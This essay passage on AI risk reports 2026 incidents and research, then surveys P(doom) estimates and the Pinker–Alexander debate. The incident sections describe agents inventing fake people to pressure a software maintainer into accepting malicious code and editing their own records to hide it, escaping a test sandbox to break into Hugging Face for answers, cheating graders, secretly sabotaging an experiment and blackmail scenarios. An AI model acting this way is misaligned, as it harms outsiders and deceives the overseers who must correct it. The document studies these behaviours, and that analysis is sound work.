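In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

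Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI says it acted as it did because the exercise was hard and it kept looking for a way to solve it. Faulty instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also broke out of the exercise in runs with sound instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, which is too many to dismiss as a freak event under those conditions.

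AISI could not be sure whether the agent thought the maintainer was real. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 extra pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer.

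After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people.

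This weakens one of the better arguments for optimism. Thorstad was reassured that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research and explained why. Mythos 5 could also give the right answer, but it acted against it.

The model's reasons were also one-sided. The maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often concluded from it that the maintainer must be an AI program planted for the exercise. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err in the other direction. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the model was drawn toward finishing the task, though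 they had no access to the training records that might confirm it.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
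| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra might act differently when the responses from its tools are real, since it wrote, correctly, in 89 percent of its runs that they were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero may not reflect restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning was that an attack would be hard to carry out, and it would be less hard for a more capable model.

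### The agents that went looking for the answers

OpenAI had a larger incident in the same month. It was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had guessed that the test answers might be there. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

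The agents worked in separate environments and had no permission to talk to each other, but they improvised a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved over a week. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

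Impossible problems played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely than a solved one to come up there, by a factor of

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents that worked on a problem for longer were also more likely to join in. Developers want agents to be persistent, because one that gives up easily is no use on hard problems, but persistence also led these agents to try things they should not have.

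OpenAI's training records are more informative than the break-in. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could query but not see. It gained access to the original, copied it and received its reward, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized probing became more common during training runs that led to the research model. One of the most capable systems anyone has built therefore failed in the same way as the agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants.

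People also did not act on an earlier warning. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

Other findings are reassuring. The agents tried to deceive automated graders, but there was little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. A page of instructions might therefore have prevented the incident, so it does not much resemble a superintelligence escaping human control. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". Most of the causes OpenAI documents do fit that description, though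 such causes can still produce a serious attack.

### Models that behave better

Severe incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and similar work. The search found four cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems, and no others as severe. All four happened during hacking tests in which the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the overall rate of about one in 120 million understates the rate among models that had one. AISI's rate of one in five comes from conditions that made it easy. Neither figure measures the risk for an ordinary company that lets an agent work unsupervised for a week.

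Developers have also fixed some of the failures that researchers found. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also found new failures. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on a model's ability to report on itself and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was more common. All ten sometimes changed or blocked the experiment without permission but told the team, and Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behavior, so the results show that models can behave this way but are a poor guide to how often they will.

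The newer Claude models seem to show the clearest improvement. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60 percent of AISI's runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports a smaller drop in Anthropic's own simulations, where severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80 percent of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 percent with Mythos 5.1. The difference between the models depends on the scenarios tested, so no single rate describes how well a model behaves.

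It is also unclear why the newer models improved. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. If they behaved better because they suspected a test, the results do not show how they would behave elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

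### Are the models acting out science fiction?

Other critics accept that the models did these things but deny that the behaviour reveals a dangerous goal. They argue that a model that blackmails an executive is reproducing a plot that appears many times in its training data.

The idea fits how developers make language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. To predict a novel well, it has to learn how a butler or a pirate would talk and act. Developers then prompt it to continue the text as an AI assistant, and train it further to be a good one. But the collection also contains many AI characters, including HAL and Skynet. If an AI assistant in a story learns that someone will switch it off at five o'clock, the model can predict that the assistant will try to prevent it. A model playing the assistant could therefore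 resist being switched off without any wish to survive.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains the theory in similar terms. The theory's best-known advocate is Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had earlier tried to prove that most goals give an agent reason to seek power. In a March 2025 essay, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Turner extended the worry from stories to serious writing. A blog post arguing that powerful AI will probably have bad goals also teaches a model to associate powerful AI, and hence perhaps itself, with bad goals. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade a large company to try the best ones. He is more cautious about the idea than some people who cite it, and has called it "pretty hypothetical".

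One reader of the essay doubted that it would matter if worried authors stopped publishing, since their posts are a tiny part of a collection of trillions of words. Another expected critics to use the theory as an easy way to blame AI risk on the people who warn about it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They pretrained four versions of a small language model on nearly the same text, changing only what it contained about AI. One version got the ordinary mixture. Another got the mixture with most discussion of AI, including fictional villains, filtered out. The last two got the ordinary mixture plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

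Each model then answered thousands of questions about what it would do as an AI assistant, choosing between a good action and a bad one that would help with many possible goals. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, as Agent-4 does, and can make the new system loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions the synthetic documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
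|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI therefore does affect how a model predicts an AI will behave. More stories about bad AI made little difference, and none on questions the documents did not cover. Examples of AI behaving well had a much larger effect. Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, so the first two models were close to guessing, while the last had clearly learned something.

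The result became more complicated when Tice and colleagues put all four models through the usual later stages of training, which teach a model to be helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. This may be because a model must be able to recognize bad behavior before training can steer it away.

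Science fiction is only partly to blame for this behaviour. The filter removed news and research along with the stories, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 45 to 31 percent was due to fiction. The models were also far too small to work as agents, and they only had to choose between two sentences, which is very different from deceiving a real person over several days.

Training text can change the role a model plays even if it doesn't mention AI or tell a story. The podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which the training data contained harmless facts about one person, such as a favorite soup or composer. The model linked these facts to Adolf Hitler and, after training, began identifying as him. The data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit, so removing evil robots from training text would not remove everything that can give a model a bad role.

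A model can also start acting like a villain after training on material that doesn't mention villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier discovery that GPT-4o gave stereotypically malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure computer code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the researcher Owain Evans says that a model trained this way would sometimes write that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". He also describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the company used it on real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work. Role-play and faulty rewards may therefore be parts of one explanation, in which a model rewarded for cheating starts to act like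 the sort of character who cheats.

### Is an imitated role less dangerous?

It made no difference to the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive whether the agent had a goal of its own or was playing a part. Lynch and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a programmer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a popular software library and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The attack put his reputation at risk, even if the agent was only imitating something in its training text.

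The takeover argument doesn't require the system to have a deeper kind of goal either, because a system that plays a scheming machine well enough will make the choices a schemer would. If it also has access to real accounts and money, those choices will have real consequences.

The explanation still matters for predicting what a system will do. People can often change a system's role by changing its instructions, and a system that drops a role so easily would be unlikely to carry out a plan lasting years. Lynch and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in a fictional fraud case. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors and removed the record of a suspicious payment at his request. In another run of the same scenario, it secretly warned the investors. That looks more like a model with no settled character than one with a secret purpose. However, developers are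 trying to make agents more persistent, and training on long tasks might settle a model's character.

The role-play theory also explains some of the evidence better than the rest. The blackmail test does read like a thriller. But the agents of July 2026 were trying to pass a test, not seeking freedom, revenge or power like rogue machines in fiction. OpenAI's records show that cheating increased because training rewarded it, which would be a problem even if nobody had written a story about a robot. If Mythos 5 was acting out anything, it was a hacking contest, and it wrongly took everyone it met to be part of the game. A system that mistakes the world for an exercise can do a great deal of damage without imitating a machine from fiction.

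### From these systems to a superintelligence

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, thinks such systems pose real but ordinary risks. He told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the fear of machines coming alive, realizing that people exploit them and rising up is "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots, though not agents, to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He thinks people should concentrate on nearer problems such as cybersecurity and product liability.

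The events of July 2026 fit Kaplan's list well. The published accounts describe agents trying to finish a test, with no sign that they wanted to rule anyone or to harm people for its own sake. Ordinary care, such as a maintainer reading the code before accepting it, was enough to stop the worst of AISI's cases. Better network controls would have prevented much of the rest. One can explain both incidents and recommend most of the right fixes without referring to superintelligence.

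But Kaplan is arguing against the idea of an uprising of conscious machines, and the researchers' argument does not depend on consciousness or resentment. The agents at OpenAI collected passwords, computer access and allies because these would help them get answers to a test, a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The incidents also support the claim that training can give capable systems aims their makers did not intend. But an agent that cheats on an exam has a narrow goal and no use for power after the exam, so the incidents provide much less support for the harder claim that a system's aims would outweigh any concern for people so strongly that it would take over.

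The trend across models is inconclusive. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted attacks in AISI's simulations rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent as the models became more capable. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8 percent with Opus 4.8 to 60 percent with Mythos 5, then fell to almost zero. Neither set of results can be extrapolated to a superintelligence, which might be trained quite differently.

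Good behavior in tests will also become weaker evidence of safety as AI systems become more capable, though bad behavior will still be evidence of a problem. Researchers could reconstruct both incidents because the agents wrote out their reasoning, including their plans to deceive, in words people could read. A system that had something to hide and was much better at recognizing tests would pass them.

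If pessimists take misbehavior as confirmation that AI is dangerous and good behavior as confirmation that it is hiding something, no observation could count against their view. A fairer test would use evidence that a system cannot easily fake, such as measurements of its internal workings or its record over years of ordinary use, where it could gain by cheating and has no particular reason to think anyone is watching.

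## How likely do experts think it is, and what are the numbers worth?

Published estimates of P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01 percent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. No AI takeover has ever happened, so its probability can't be estimated by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Some people instead break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities, while others estimate the overall probability directly.

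### Multiplying the steps to disaster

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith listed the steps that would have to happen by 2070 for AI systems to cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power, and gave each a probability assuming that all the earlier ones had happened.

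| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
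| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent.

Small changes to the numbers make a big difference to the result. If the first five were each ten percentage points higher, the result would be 12 percent, and if they were ten points lower, it would be under 2 percent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and keeps his original numbers for the other four would also get about 10 percent.

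Splitting a risk into many steps can also make it look smaller than the estimator believes it is. Most people hesitate to give a 95 percent probability to anything decades away. But someone who never goes above 80 percent can't get more than 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, from six steps, however worried they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The remedy is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, the next step would be more likely because safety measures would have failed badly, but less likely because governments would be paying attention.

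### Multiplying the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who reduced the case for danger to two premises, work from the other direction. They ask what could save humanity, and describe four "survival stories":

1. Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity.
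4. People can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

They compare the four to slices of Swiss cheese, since disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in the same place. Let *s* be the chance that a story saves humanity once the stories before it have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄).

If each story has an even chance of coming true, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. If each has a one in ten chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

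If four survival stories were equally likely to work, each would need about an 82 percent chance of working to bring the risk below one in a thousand. Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk is unreasonably confident, because every story faces its own difficulty. For example, a ban would need the agreement of countries that each want the benefits of advanced AI. But someone who is almost certain that AI progress will stall can consider the risk low even if they expect the other three stories to fail.

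The long period they consider, a few thousand years, makes all four stories harder to believe. If oversight has a 99.9 percent chance of working in any given year, the chance that it works every year for 3,000 years is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The chance that the same oversight works every year for the next thirty years is about 97 percent.

Leonard Dung objects that the list may leave out some ways to survive. For instance, if there were many superintelligent systems, the aligned ones might restrain the others. Adding a fifth survival story with an even chance of coming true would halve the 6.25 percent risk to about 3 percent, but adding one with a one-in-ten chance would only lower the 66 percent risk to 59 percent. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper limit on the risk, and suggests combining it with more direct estimates, which may give a lower limit.

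In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Illness, a better party and trouble with the babysitter cover most of the reasons he might not come. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is. People know why guests miss parties because they have been to so many, but nobody has experience with superintelligence.

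They are willing to add Dung's story as a fifth, and offer a simple model of it. Suppose each AI system has a 50% chance of being aligned. With only one system, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. With many, about half would be aligned, and if they all bargained peacefully, humanity might keep about half of the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to a 50% risk of extinction. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned half might easily be able to kill everyone, or the aligned systems might be weaker because being safe limits what they can do.

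Rory Svarc argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since rival states seldom annihilate each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter each other because their power is roughly comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that they meant to give reasons for thinking alignment less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail.

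Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that anger about automation could lead to a ban on more capable AI. Cappelen and colleagues know of few encouraging precedents. The Luddites failed to keep machines out of the English textile industry, though New Jersey still bars drivers from pumping their own gasoline, under a law that grew out of worries about automation. A ban won by workers in Europe would not stop research in the United States or China either.

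Kate Vredenburgh welcomes the approach in her commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), because it divides up the possible futures better. She also raises the possibility that people survive but live badly for a very long time. Cappelen and colleagues admit that their definition of doom leaves this out. They think it unlikely, because an AI system that took enough resources to reduce people to bare subsistence would probably take the rest too.

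### What the surveys asked

Most published figures come from people who answered a question without working through the steps of an argument. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and defends their methods in the group's *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

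The 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A journalist could truthfully report either 5 or 16 percent as the researchers' estimate.

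The wording also mattered. Another group in the same survey estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 percent, higher than the median for the broader question, even though one cause can't be more likely than all the possible causes together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to believe in.

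AI Impacts released its 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) reports that more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median was at least 10 percent. That is apparently double the 2023 figure, but Alexander does not say which version of the question this was, and the median for one version had already reached 10 percent in 2023. He also reports that 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He stresses that most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the theory that such warnings are marketing.

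In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually a few months or years ahead. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so permanent disempowerment without such deaths did not count. This definition alone could explain why both groups gave lower figures than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but not why the two groups' medians differed about eightfold.

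Forecasters who predict elections well may not predict AI well. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, but this does not show that either was wrong about extinction.

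Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. If superforecasters still consider extinction much less likely than experts do, doubts about AI's abilities probably aren't the main reason.

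A newer panel considered a much broader range of disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But financial losses above $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and one very bad cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

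| Who answered | What counted | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | No date in the words Alexander quotes | More than half said at least 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
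| Expert panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% for the most severe risk |

Results also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons, including that people worried about AI are more likely to attend. Every voluntary survey has a milder form of this self-selection problem.

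Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, and 88 percent of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The answers probably repeat human estimates in part, since 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts. They should therefore not be counted as 241 more expert opinions.

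### One person, several numbers

Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that period. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46 percent, near people whose figures may refer only to extinction.

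The conditions and dates attached to an estimate matter just as much. Klainerman cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may expect governments to act, in which case his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's.

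### Why informed people disagree

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, for about two months of discussion. Both groups used the same definition of an existential catastrophe, but the worried group still ended up putting the chance of one by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

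In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, causes were the largest source of disagreement, yet speakers left about a third of their claims about causes unstated, compared with 5 percent of their forecasts. This helps explain why talking made so little difference, since two people can argue about when superintelligence will arrive without discussing what they think would happen next.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether what Cappelen and colleagues call oversight can fail without disaster. LeCun thinks it can fail many times, because he expects a long contest between attacks and defenses in which people recover from each failure and improve. Yampolskiy thinks it can't fail even once. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because software that changes itself would have to avoid serious errors for a century or more, and people would have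 no chance to recover from a fatal one.

Such disagreements are about how the world works, so evidence could in principle settle them. A record of how often people caught and corrected misbehaving AI systems would be direct evidence about LeCun's claim. It would be weaker evidence about Yampolskiy's, which is about systems much more capable than any in the record.

### Moods with decimal points?

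Pinker notes that Scott Alexander's estimate for extinction, between one in five and one in three, makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Behind the joke is a serious complaint that such a figure only puts a precise number on a feeling. Nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, as they could from a bet on Rubio.

Several writers made similar complaints in autumn 2026, after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that stating a probability implies expertise, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) described it as making up a number. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argued that no data support Hubinger's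 figure, but gave its deadline as 2030 instead of 2036, which shows how easily the conditions attached to a number get lost.

The critics are right that P(doom) is not a measurement. When a weather forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one such day in ten. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. The second digit in "16.2 percent" comes from the survey's arithmetic and is not evidence about the future.

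But a probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, and a belief is easier to criticize when it is stated as a number than in words. If Carlsmith had written only that disaster was "unlikely but worrying", nobody could have worked out which of his six steps mattered most. People can also check some steps in a chain long before the end. In 2021, for example, people could only forecast whether companies would have strong incentives to build capable agents. By 2026, it was clear that they did.

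Decisions about the danger require some estimate of its probability, which is the usual defense of these numbers. A government that ignores the danger is acting as if the probability were very small, even if no minister names a figure. But many decisions need only a rough estimate. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the danger. It would lower the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' median estimate in the tournament, and by 0.3 points on the experts'. Both groups should support the rule if it costs no more than society would pay to avoid a 0.01 percent chance of extinction, but only the experts should support it if it costs ten times that amount.

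Cheap measures, such as testing models before release, might therefore be worthwhile on either estimate. The exact figure matters most for expensive measures, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, and critics have good reason to object to basing those on an invented number. Multiplying even a tiny probability of extinction by the value of everyone's life can seem to justify almost any cost. Anyone who proposes such a measure should at least show the steps behind the estimate and say how much the answer changes if one of them is wrong.

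## Why do critics call the scenarios science fiction, and is that a good objection?

Some critics regard AI takeover as science fiction, so they won't argue about whether its chance is 1 percent or 20 percent. Some mean that the scenario sounds like a film, others that nobody has explained how it would happen, and others that the people who warn about it have something to sell. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

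### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The complaints grew louder in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on X that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives." His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him with the estimate of more than 10 percent that several columnists then attacked. On September 20, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate out of frustration with Pinker's social media posts about AI. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people feared AI only because they were men, or that their unconventional lives made them untrustworthy.

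Pinker answered six days later in the magazine Quillette. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the vote depends on who is in the audience. He apologized for any offense and denied having called Alexander names. But he stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximizer that uses human bodies as raw material.

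On October 6 Alexander agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, though he had proposed one. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and replied to his arguments, including the one about whether intelligence is a single quantity. On November 23 Pinker published a much longer essay, which opens with the race ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander coauthored. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was only about six weeks away, but acknowledged that the authors had called 2027 the most likely single year and that their median dates were later.

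The two men were arguing about the danger of AI and about whether Pinker had been fair to people who fear it. Even if he was unfair, that would not make their fears any more realistic.

### A film plot without a mechanism

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) divides the risks of AI into observable ones, which include job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, and speculative ones, which include superintelligence with bad goals. He thinks the speculative risks divert attention to science fiction because, sixty years after I. J. Good's paper, nobody had seen an AI system keep improving itself, develop its own strategic awareness, or become impossible to align.

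This is a real argument, and calling the scenarios fiction adds nothing to it. But he wrote in November 2025, and a later event has weakened part of his case. The following July, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI planned an attack that nobody had ordered. That was not an intelligence explosion, so part of his case still holds. However, a government that responds only to dangers it has already observed can deal with job losses as they occur, but would notice an irreversible takeover too late.

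Newport makes the complaint about mechanisms more directly, calling the idea of self-improving AI a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. Writers who supply details face the opposite complaint. *AI 2027* describes a takeover month by month, and Pinker quotes the part in which an AI system triggers its hidden biological weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. The two complaints are still compatible, because the general argument needs a reason to expect each kind of step, and describing the last step vividly doesn't give a reason to expect the first.

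Other critics accept the mechanism but expect people to interrupt it. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker imagined an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and wrote, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) classifies this as an argument from checkpoints. Before an AI system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, automate the economy, give it access to terrible weapons and leave it switched on, and they could refuse at any of these points.

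Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists, because it could manipulate the people in charge of them. They take the earlier checkpoints more seriously, and regard the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause as an attempt to use one. Pinker's advice not to build the doomsday computer is also what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend in the title of their book. It works only if people can identify that machine in advance and every company that could build it holds back.

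### Human ambitions and religious hopes

In a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson, Pinker repeated his charge that pessimists project human drives onto machines. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* gave the usual reply that instrumental convergence does not depend on such drives.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a subtler version of the objection in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Elon Musk had imagined an AI built to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang observed that a system that grows at any cost, without considering whether to stop, behaves like a technology company. He suspected that people in Silicon Valley imagine superintelligence as ruthless capitalism because they know no other way to behave.

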